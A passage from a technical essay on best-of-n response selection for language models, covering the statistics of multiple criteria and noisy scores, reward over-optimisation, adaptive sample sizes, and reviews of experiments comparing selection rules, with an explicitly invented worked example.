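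Now suppose a response has to meet $k$ requirements, and a random response meets each of them half the time. If the requirements are independent, a response meets all of them with probability $2^{-k}$, and the chance that at least one of $n$ responses does is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-k})^n$$

For a 95% chance of success, the developer needs 5 draws with one requirement, 23 with three and 191 with six. Each extra requirement roughly doubles the number of draws needed.

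Positive correlation between the criteria can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the scores are normal, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and a response must score above the median on each criterion. We can then write the score on criterion $j$ as $X_j - X_0$, where $X_0, \dots, X_k$ are independent and have the same distribution. A response meets every requirement when $X_0$ is the lowest of these $k+1$ numbers, which has probability $1/(k+1)$. The developer therefore needs 11 draws instead of 23 for three requirements, and 20 instead of 191 for six.

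Negative correlation between criteria increases the number of draws needed. Among the mould replies, A is the most complete and the least safe, perhaps because the strongest treatments need the most explanation. If two criteria have a correlation of −0.8, only about 10% of responses beat the median on both, compared with 25% if they are independent, and the developer needs 28 draws instead of 11. If the two criteria conflict completely, no number of draws will help, and the developer has to change the prompt or the model. Before paying for a larger $n$, it is worth checking stored score tables to see how often responses meet all the requirements together.

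### How many responses remain undominated

Removing dominated responses is uncontroversial, but it seldom leaves just one. Suppose 16 responses have independent scores for accuracy and completeness, without ties. If they are sorted from most to least accurate, the $i$th response is undominated when it has the highest completeness score of the first $i$, which happens with probability $1/i$. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of undominated responses.

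With three criteria, the response in place $i$ must be undominated on the other two criteria among the first $i$ responses. The same reasoning works for any number of criteria, so if $U_k(n)$ is the expected number undominated,

$$U_2(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i}, \qquad U_k(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{U_{k-1}(i)}{i}$$

Of 16 responses, about 3.4 are undominated with two criteria, 6.5 with three and 13.6 with six. The choice is settled only if one response is best on every criterion, and the probability of that is 1 in 16 with two criteria and 1 in 256 with three. Drawing 64 responses instead of 16 increases the number of undominated responses with three criteria from 6.5 to about 12. All three mould replies are undominated, which is unsurprising because the expected number is 2.4.

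Positive correlation between the criteria reduces these numbers. Only one response remains if the criteria agree completely, and all 16 remain if two criteria conflict completely. In most cases the developer still needs a rule for trading off the criteria.

If that rule is a sum, the gain from selection is spread over the criteria. Suppose $k$ normally distributed criteria have equal weights and equal spreads, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. If $m_n$ is the expected lead from the table above, the winner's expected lead on each criterion is

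$$m_n \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With one criterion, the best of 16 responses scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With three independent criteria, it scores only 1.02 above the mean on each, and reaching 1.77 on all three would take more than 500 draws. If the criteria have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the best of 16 scores 1.44 above the mean on each.

### Selecting on noisy scores

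Real scores contain errors, whether from the judge, the rubric or the prompt. Let a response's score be its true quality $q$ plus an independent error, $s = q + e$. If both parts are normal, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, and the errors average zero, then

$$E[q - \mu \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality. If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent lead is noise. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the best of 16 responses seems to be 2.50 above average but is really only 1.25 above. A high score can come from a good response or a lucky error, and selecting the highest score favours both.

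In this example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, so the developer gets 71% of the gain that a perfect score would give, as shown earlier. The developer would need about 100 draws to match what a perfect score achieves with 16.

Better scoring is often a cheaper way to improve the result than drawing more responses. If the judge scores each of 16 responses twice and its errors are independent, the winner's true lead over the average response rises from 1.25 to 1.44 standard deviations. Drawing 32 responses and scoring each once raises it to 1.46, but requires generating 16 more responses. With the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 that Landesberg found for GPT-5, 16 draws gain only 0.48 standard deviations, slightly less than a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would gain from four.

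### How noise takes over a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, the criterion with the noisiest scores can have the most influence. Suppose responses vary independently in true accuracy, completeness and safety, with a standard deviation of one point on each. Suppose also that the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on accuracy and completeness, but 2 points on safety. The variances of the scores are then 1.25, 1.25 and 5, so safety accounts for two-thirds of the variance in an equally weighted sum.

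On average, the best of 16 responses appears to lead by 3.2 points on safety and 0.8 on each of the other criteria, but its true lead is 0.64 points on every criterion. Four-fifths of the apparent lead on safety is noise, and errors in the safety scores also reduce the gains in accuracy and completeness.

One remedy is to multiply each weight by the share of the score's variance that reflects true quality, which is 0.8 for accuracy and completeness and 0.2 for safety. This raises the total true lead from 1.93 points to 2.37, the most possible with any weights here. But the lead on safety falls from 0.64 to 0.26, which a developer who cares about fumes may not accept. Scoring safety four times and averaging the results works better if the errors are independent. With equal weights, this raises the true lead to 0.83 on every criterion.

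### When more draws make the winner worse

With normally distributed errors, noise makes each draw less valuable, but the winner's expected true quality still rises with $n$. Over-optimisation requires errors that become more harmful among the highest scores. Suppose a judge scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly and gives the highest possible score to the remaining one, whose quality is three standard deviations below average. The winner's expected quality is 1.69 standard deviations above average with 16 draws and 2.01 with 64. It then falls to 1.51 above average with 256 draws and 0.76 below average with 1,024, which is worse than choosing one response at random.

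Huang and colleagues analyse this problem for a single score. They assume that the reward model has a small mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, on responses drawn from the original model. They compare best-of-n with a hypothetical better model, and measure how hard that model is to imitate by its coverage coefficient:

$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the original model and $\pi^*$ is the better one. If the better model gives only the best 1% of the original model's responses, in the same proportions, $C$ is 100.

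Once $n$ is large enough relative to $C$, the true reward from best-of-n falls short of the better model's by at most a constant times

$$R\,\frac{C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R$ is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as $n$ grows because the sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make a badly scored response up to $n$ times as likely.

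Even with the best $n$, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for the best possible method. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore reduce this shortfall by a factor of only about 100. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general. However, with a well-chosen $n$, it is close to optimal when the better model makes no response more than a modest number of times likelier than the sampled model does. Tasks with right and wrong answers can meet this condition, because keeping only the right answers makes each of them likelier by the same factor.

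Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a cut-off and accepts a response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. This limits how much more likely any response can become, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of responses $n$ grows. In one test, Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems and the smallest of four reward models scored the answers. Choosing the best of 8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4% for the new method. Many of the differences across tasks were not significant. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its main setting but left $n$ at 8,192 for best-of-n.

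### Judging the result by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that best-of-n looks worse than it is because the earlier analysis measures expected reward. Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons, so the size of a reward means little on its own. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the selected response beats one from the original model. They define the reward model's error as how often it ranks two typical responses in the wrong order, with ties counting as half.

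By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier proof relies on rare responses with very high rewards, and missing one greatly lowers the expected reward but hardly changes the win rate. Best-of-n still over-optimises because the part of the bound that comes from the reward model's errors grows in proportion to $n$.

Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top $1/M$ of the responses. With 256 responses and $M = 16$, the software picks one of the top 16, which has an expected percentile of about 97%, compared with 94% for best-of-16 and 99.6% for best-of-256. No response becomes much more than 16 times as likely as in a single draw from the model, and increasing the number of responses $n$ doesn't weaken this limit. The developer still has to choose $M$, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more common.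 Their results are theorems, so they don't show how much the method helps in practice.

Which analysis is more relevant depends on how much harm a bad choice can do. Win rate counts every loss equally, so a reply whose advice would fill a bathroom with harmful fumes counts the same as one that is slightly duller than its rival. Expected reward can give the harmful reply more weight, provided that the reward reflects how serious the harm is. For safety, the more pessimistic expected-reward analysis seems the better guide.

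### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The methods so far limit how strongly selection can favour any response. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of responses that look unlike the model's usual output. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network predicts unfamiliar responses badly, so its error $\alpha(x,y)$ serves as a warning that the score may be unreliable. The selection rule maximises

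$$\hat{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 draws. The table gives accuracy at the best $n$ and then at 512. The network learned only from responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the other two benchmarks test whether it works on unfamiliar prompts.

| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
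|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced over-optimisation on all three benchmarks but didn't eliminate it. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that its scores made the results worse.

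The penalty may also favour conventional responses. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, probably because it ignored the required format. The penalty is useful when correct answers look alike, but for a question about mould, it could lower the rank of an unusual correct reply or favour a familiar one that recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals. A developer would have to test the method separately for safety.

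### Training on several attributes

None of these three papers deals with several criteria. Zhang and colleagues do, but only when they train the reward model. Their model has two outputs that share one internal representation. One is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, and the other is trained to predict scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Training on attribute scores is meant to help the shared representation distinguish kinds of quality, and so make the preference output harder to exploit.

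One experiment selected from up to 405 Gemma-2B-it responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which came from a different source than the training data. Scores from a larger reward model served as the measure of true quality. Two jointly trained versions clearly outperformed the other methods. Training separate preference and attribute models and combining their scores did worse in best-of-n than using a preference model alone, so adding weak attribute scores can make selection worse. With Mistral-7B as the base of the reward model, the ordinary preference model showed no clear over-optimisation on these prompts.

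In the jointly trained model, using only the preference output worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If preferences and attributes are positively correlated, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score but not a minimum score on any single attribute, so a response like A could have a good average and still be dangerous.

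The experiment therefore supports using several criteria to train a reward model, but it still selected responses by a single number. It doesn't show whether a rule that combines separate scores for accuracy, completeness and safety resists over-optimisation. An error on one criterion can make such a rule fail. If the judge overlooked the fumes and gave A a 9 for safety, A would dominate both B and C, and the sum, product, lowest score and median would all select it.

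### Choosing $n$ for each prompt

A fixed $n$ wastes draws on easy prompts and may be too small for hard ones. If responses arrive one at a time, the developer can stop when the expected gain from another draw falls below its cost. When the best response so far is at percentile $u$ (as a fraction), one more draw raises the percentile by $(1-u)^2/2$ on average. If a draw costs $c$ on the same scale, the rule is to stop once

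$$u \geq 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

With $c = 0.001$, drawing stops once a response reaches the 95.5th percentile, which takes about 22 draws on average. The selected response has an expected percentile of 97.8%, which best-of-n would need about 44 draws to match. Stopping this way uses fewer draws because it ends early on prompts where a high-scoring response comes early, but the user has to wait while the model writes one response after another.

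Developers who process many prompts offline can divide a fixed number of draws among them. In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) draw a few responses to every prompt, estimate how the rewards are distributed, and give each remaining draw to the prompt where it should help most. This greedy method is optimal if the estimates are right, because each further draw on a prompt adds no more expected reward than the one before.

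In one example, each draw has a 95% chance of being correct for one prompt and a 5% chance for another. Drawing 25 responses to each prompt gives 1.72 correct answers on average. Drawing ten responses to each and then giving the other 30 draws to a prompt that has no correct answer yet raises this to 1.87. On real prompts with 12 combinations of language model and reward model, the method beat equal allocation and remained competitive when equal allocation had 20% more draws. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* points out that the method doesn't help with a single prompt, because it would still use the whole budget and take twice as long.

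For a user waiting for a reply, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* proposes drawing at most two batches. After the first, the software knows how good the best response is and how long the batch took. A slow first batch usually means that the second will be slow too. If the best response is at percentile $u$, a second batch of $N$ responses should raise the percentile by

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

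The software chooses the $N$ for which this gain most exceeds the predicted penalty for computing and waiting, and stops if the gain doesn't exceed the penalty for any $N$. For example, 16 more responses add 0.14 on average when $u$ is 0.8, but only 0.016 when $u$ is 0.95. If the penalty for the batch is 0.05, it is worth drawing only when $u$ is 0.8. If a busy server raises the penalty to 0.2, the batch isn't worth drawing in either case.

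The true percentile is unknown in practice, so the method estimates it from the first batch. It then uses results from other prompts to correct this estimate, which is usually too high and would make the software stop too early.

The researchers simulated the method with stored rewards from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. They counted waiting time as an equivalent number of extra responses and compared the total cost with that of best-of-40 at the same expected percentile. When waiting cost nothing, the method saved 10.1%, and it would have saved 25.0% if it had known the true percentiles. When each second of waiting cost as much as 100 responses, the results depended on how batch size affects speed:

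| How waiting time depends on batch size | Saving without measuring the first batch's time | Saving with it |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half of it grows with batch size | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| Proportional to batch size | 9.9% | 28.2% |

These figures assume that waiting times vary widely and that the first batch's time predicts the second's very well. The researchers haven't tested the method on a live server, so a developer should check both assumptions before expecting large savings.

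With several criteria, the same rules apply to a response's percentile on a fixed combined score. If responses must also meet minimum scores, the first batch can be used to estimate how common acceptable responses are. If none of 16 passes, the pass rate is probably below 17%, and refusing may be better than drawing many more.

All of these stopping rules treat the score as true quality, so following them won't reveal when further draws have begun to select responses the judge overrates. The developer therefore also needs an upper limit on $n$. A reasonable way to choose it is to draw many responses to a set of test prompts, have people or reliable checks assess the winners at each $n$, and place the limit where quality levels off on any safety criterion, even if the combined score is still rising.

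## Experiments that compare selection rules

Developers can use theory to work out which rules are defensible, but they need experiments to find out which one returns better responses. In the cleanest design, researchers apply every rule to the same score tables, and someone then assesses the selected responses. This assessment has to be independent of the scores. Otherwise it favours the rule that fits the scores best, even where the scores are wrong. Researchers should also tune the rules equally, and the difference in response quality between rules has to be larger than chance would produce. Few published experiments meet all these conditions, and many change the scoring model along with the rule.

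### Standardised scores against the Borda count

The most direct comparison is in *Sélection de résumés par aspect pour le déploiement industriel* (Hatoum, Combes and colleagues, 2026), which studied summaries that focus on one aspect of a document, such as the methods of a scientific paper. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 12 summaries for each document and aspect, using six prompts at two temperatures. Small specialised models scored each summary for coverage, relevance to the aspect and factual consistency. One selection rule standardised the scores on each criterion by their mean and standard deviation among the 12 summaries, then averaged the results. The other was the Borda count. Under both rules, a summary's score depends on the other candidates, so both can produce the reversals described earlier.

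The two rules ranked the summaries almost identically. Their average Kendall correlation (the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders) was 0.863. Twelve summaries form 66 pairs, so the rules disagreed on the order of four or five pairs on average. The study doesn't report how often the rules chose different winners, which matters more for selection.

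People then ranked summaries in 147 smaller sets, each with five generated summaries and one written by a person. On a measure that gives most weight to the top places, the Borda count scored 0.742 and the standardised average 0.739. The Borda count agreed with people on 54.4% of pairs and the standardised average on 53.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Hatoum and colleagues did not run a significance test. Given the reported spread, the 0.003 gap between the two scores would exceed two standard errors only if the two rules' results had a correlation above 0.99 across the sets.

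Two other tests favoured the Borda count. In one, the researchers added five standard deviations to one or two scores of randomly chosen summaries and measured how well each rule preserved its original ranking. With 30% of the summaries corrupted, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.630 for the Borda count and 0.538 for the average. With 60% corrupted, it was 0.503 for both. However, a rule can also preserve a poor ranking. In the other test, the Borda winners were closer to the human-written summaries, but the researchers measured closeness with the same three scores they had used to select the winners. The human rankings are the best evidence of quality, and they don't show a difference between the rules.

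### Selecting by the lowest reward

In a 2024 workshop paper, *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, Yoon, Bankes and colleagues applied the lowest-score rule to reward models. This cautious rule is meant for cases where nobody knows how much users care about each criterion.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor method, which chooses among partial responses. At each step, the model generates 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each. The method shifts weight towards the lowest-scoring criteria and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted sum. The paper mainly compares this method with the same procedure using equal weights.

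In one experiment, GPT-4o judged responses on helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if the worse of its two results beat the worse result for the unmodified model's response. The new method won 59.1% of the time, and equal weights won 57.6%. If GPT-4o judged the same 1,024 prompts as the study's main test, the gap is about 15 prompts and each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

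The gains looked larger when the researchers measured them with the reward models that had guided the selection, reaching 20% over some of the alternatives. On another dataset with five criteria, equal weights improved the other criteria at the expense of safety, while the new method raised the lowest reward. These results show that the method does what its designers intended, but they don't show that users would prefer its responses. The experiments also didn't compare the rules on the same candidates, because each continuation a rule selects changes what the model writes next.

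### Penalising disagreement between ratings

There is stronger evidence for caution when the columns of the table are different people's ratings instead of separate criteria. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, compared rules on a fixed pool of responses to each prompt. Their basic rule gives a response with ratings $r_1, \dots, r_m$ the value

$$V = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\theta r_j}\right)$$

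$V$ is close to the average rating when $\theta$ is close to zero, and approaches the lowest rating as $\theta$ grows. If we treat the three scores of each mould reply as ratings from three people, the rule selects A when $\theta$ is 0.05, C when it is 0.5 and B when it is 1.

The version that did best shortlists every response whose value is within a fixed distance of the highest, then returns the one whose ratings vary least. People whose ratings were not used in the selection gave its choices an average of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing by the average alone. Across 500 prompts, the new rule did better on 155, worse on 44 and equally well on 301, a split that would almost never occur by chance. The gains came mostly from prompts on which raters disagreed. The new rule did better on 51 and worse on 4 in the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, compared with 11 and 9 in the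 fifth with the least.

The comparison isn't completely even, because Zou and colleagues tuned the settings of their rule on separate prompts, while an average has no settings to tune. The shortlist also makes the choice unstable. Suppose it includes every response within one point of the highest value. If response P has a value of 7.0 and Q has 6.5 but less varied ratings, Q wins. Adding a third response with a value of 7.8 and very mixed ratings removes Q from the shortlist, so P wins.

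### Counting approvals

Another rule turns each score into a yes or no and counts the approvals. If a score of 6 or more counts as approval, B wins among the mould replies with three approvals, against two each for A and C. If the threshold is 7, B gets none, and A and C tie.

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, tested this rule with 16 responses per question. Two inexpensive language models gave the approvals, using prompts that covered different aspects of a response, such as mathematical correctness or logical soundness, and different ways of checking them. The outcome measure was whether the chosen answer was correct, which doesn't depend on the verifiers' approvals.

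Counting approvals beat best-of-n with a trained reward model in 21 of 32 combinations of language model and benchmark, tied in 5 and lost in 6. With Gemini 1.5 Flash on 300 mathematics questions, for example, it reached 66.0%, compared with 61.7% for the reward model and 59.0% for majority voting. The 4.3-point lead over the reward model is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference between two separate samples of that size, about 3.9 points. Counting approvals also won 15 of the 16 comparisons on the two benchmarks with 300 test questions, which is stronger evidence, but those comparisons reuse the same questions and verifiers, so they aren't independent.

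The researchers also tuned the set of verifiers but not the reward model. They started with 20 verifiers and kept the subset that worked best on validation questions for each benchmark. In eight comparisons, using all 20 instead of the tuned subset lowered accuracy by 0 to 4 points.

Lifshitz and colleagues also tested whether using varied checks works better than repeating the best one. With the same number of verdicts, the varied set scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, but its average lead was only 1.2 points on a benchmark with 300 questions and 1.5 points on one with 100. On the smaller benchmark, the varied set scored anywhere from 8 points higher to 6 points lower, depending on the model. This is weak evidence that selecting with several criteria works better than selecting with the best single one.

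### Pairwise voting

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe a translation system that selects by round-robin voting. A language model compares every pair of candidates in both orders, and the candidate with the most wins after subtracting losses is the output. To test the rule, the researchers took translations that human experts had already scored, and sampled eight for each source text. The table shows how often each method found the translation with the highest human score:

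| Method | English to Chinese (198 texts) | English to Russian (200 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise voting with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| Separate scores from MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The human scores are independent of both methods. For Russian, pairwise voting found the best translation for 72 texts and the metric for 35, a gap far larger than chance would explain. For Chinese, the counts were 40 and 36, which is no real difference.

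Even the Russian result doesn't show that voting is the better rule, because the judge changed as well. MetricX is a specialised translation metric, while Gemini is a general language model that might also have done well by scoring each translation separately. Landesberg kept the judge the same and got mixed results from pairwise judging. With eight candidates, pairwise judging also takes 56 comparisons instead of eight separate scores.

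*Reinforced Agent* (2026) compares two ways of reviewing five candidate actions by an AI agent on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The reviewer either grades each candidate or picks one without giving scores. Grading averaged 51.0% under one version of the reviewing set-up and 53.8% under another, while direct picking averaged 47.3% and 52.5%. The agent scored 48.7% without a reviewer. Changing the version moved direct picking by 5.2 points, more than the gap between the methods under either version, so tuning one rule more than another could easily produce an apparent difference between them.

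### Best-of-n with rubrics

Recent experiments with rubrics mostly show that selecting from several responses beats taking a single one, which is easier to beat than another selection rule. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges chose among 4 to 40 responses to medical and scientific questions. The chosen responses scored higher than a single response in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 responses and 17.2 with 40. The candidates' average score stayed close to that of a single response, so the gain came from the selection and not from better candidates.

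A separate, stronger model graded the winners, but it also used a rubric. If a fault such as harmful fumes isn't in the rubric, it won't lower the grade. The medical training study described earlier found a gap of this kind between rubric scores and physicians' criteria.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tests rubrics for choosing among 16 attempts to fix a software problem. An AI agent explores the code repository and then writes a rubric for the task. Selecting by this rubric scored 40.6% with one code-writing model and 54.2% with another, compared with 37.1% and 50.2% for the best method that scored the attempts without exploring the repository. Some of the advantage may therefore come from knowing the code rather than from using a rubric.

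### Testing a rule on your own prompts

These studies don't identify a best rule, and their results might not carry over to another task or judge anyway. A developer can run a more relevant test in five steps:

1. Set aside prompts that resemble real use, and don't use them to choose weights, minimum scores, anchors or $n$. Tune each rule on other prompts, with similar effort.
2. Draw and score the responses to each held-out prompt once, and apply every rule to the same stored tables.
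3. Add two baselines: choosing at random and choosing by the best single criterion. Use the tuning prompts to decide which criterion that is.
4. Count how often two rules choose different responses.
5. For those prompts only, ask people which response is better. Show the two responses in random order, without the scores or the names of the rules.

When two rules choose the same response, there is nothing to compare. If human reviewers are too expensive, an LLM can replace them. It should be a different model from the judge that scored the responses, but it may still make the same mistakes, so a developer should have people check at least a sample of the reviewer model's verdicts.

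If the rules differ on $d$ prompts and reviewers prefer one rule's response on $w$ of them, where $w$ is more than half of $d$, the developer can compare the result with coin flips. If neither rule were better, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

$$p = 2\sum_{i=w}^{d}\binom{d}{i}\frac{1}{2^d}$$

### An invented example with 200 prompts

Suppose a developer tests a weighted sum on 200 held-out prompts, with eight responses to each. All the results here are invented:

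| Weighted sum compared with | Different choices | Weighted sum preferred | Other choice preferred | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum score | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Accuracy alone | 90 | 50 | 40 | 34% |
| Random choice | 175 | 119 | 56 | Below 0.01% |

Choosing the response with the highest sum of scores is probably better than choosing the one with the highest minimum score. The two rules disagree on 60 of the 200 prompts (30%), and the sum wins 40 of those and loses 20. Coin flips would give a split at least this uneven only 1.3% of the time. The sum's net gain is 20 prompts, or 10 percentage points. The true share of disagreements it would win could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 77%, which corresponds to a net gain of roughly 2 to 16 points.

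Asking reviewers about all 200 prompts would have made the result less clear. The rules chose the same response on 140 of them, so reviewers would have been choosing between identical texts and would have split about 70 to 70. The total would then have been about 110 to 90, and 200 coin flips produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

The comparison with accuracy alone gave a split of 50 to 40, which is common by chance, so the developer hasn't shown that the other criteria improve the choice. But the test may be too small to detect an improvement. If reviewers truly preferred one rule's response 60% of the time, a test with 60 disagreements would give a $p$ below 5% only about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need about 190 disagreements, which would take roughly 650 prompts if the rules differed on 30% of them.

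Testing many rules makes a false positive more likely. If ten rules were no better or worse than the current one and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one showed a difference with $p$ below 5%. The developer should therefore confirm a promising result on new prompts.

Judging only the disagreements shows which rule is better but not whether either is good enough. Both rules might choose the same dangerous reply, and reviewers would never see it. To assess safety, they should also check the replies on which the rules agree. Even if they found no dangerous reply among all 200 that the weighted sum selected, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% of prompts. A developer who needs stronger assurance has to test more prompts, preferably ones likely to produce dangerous replies.
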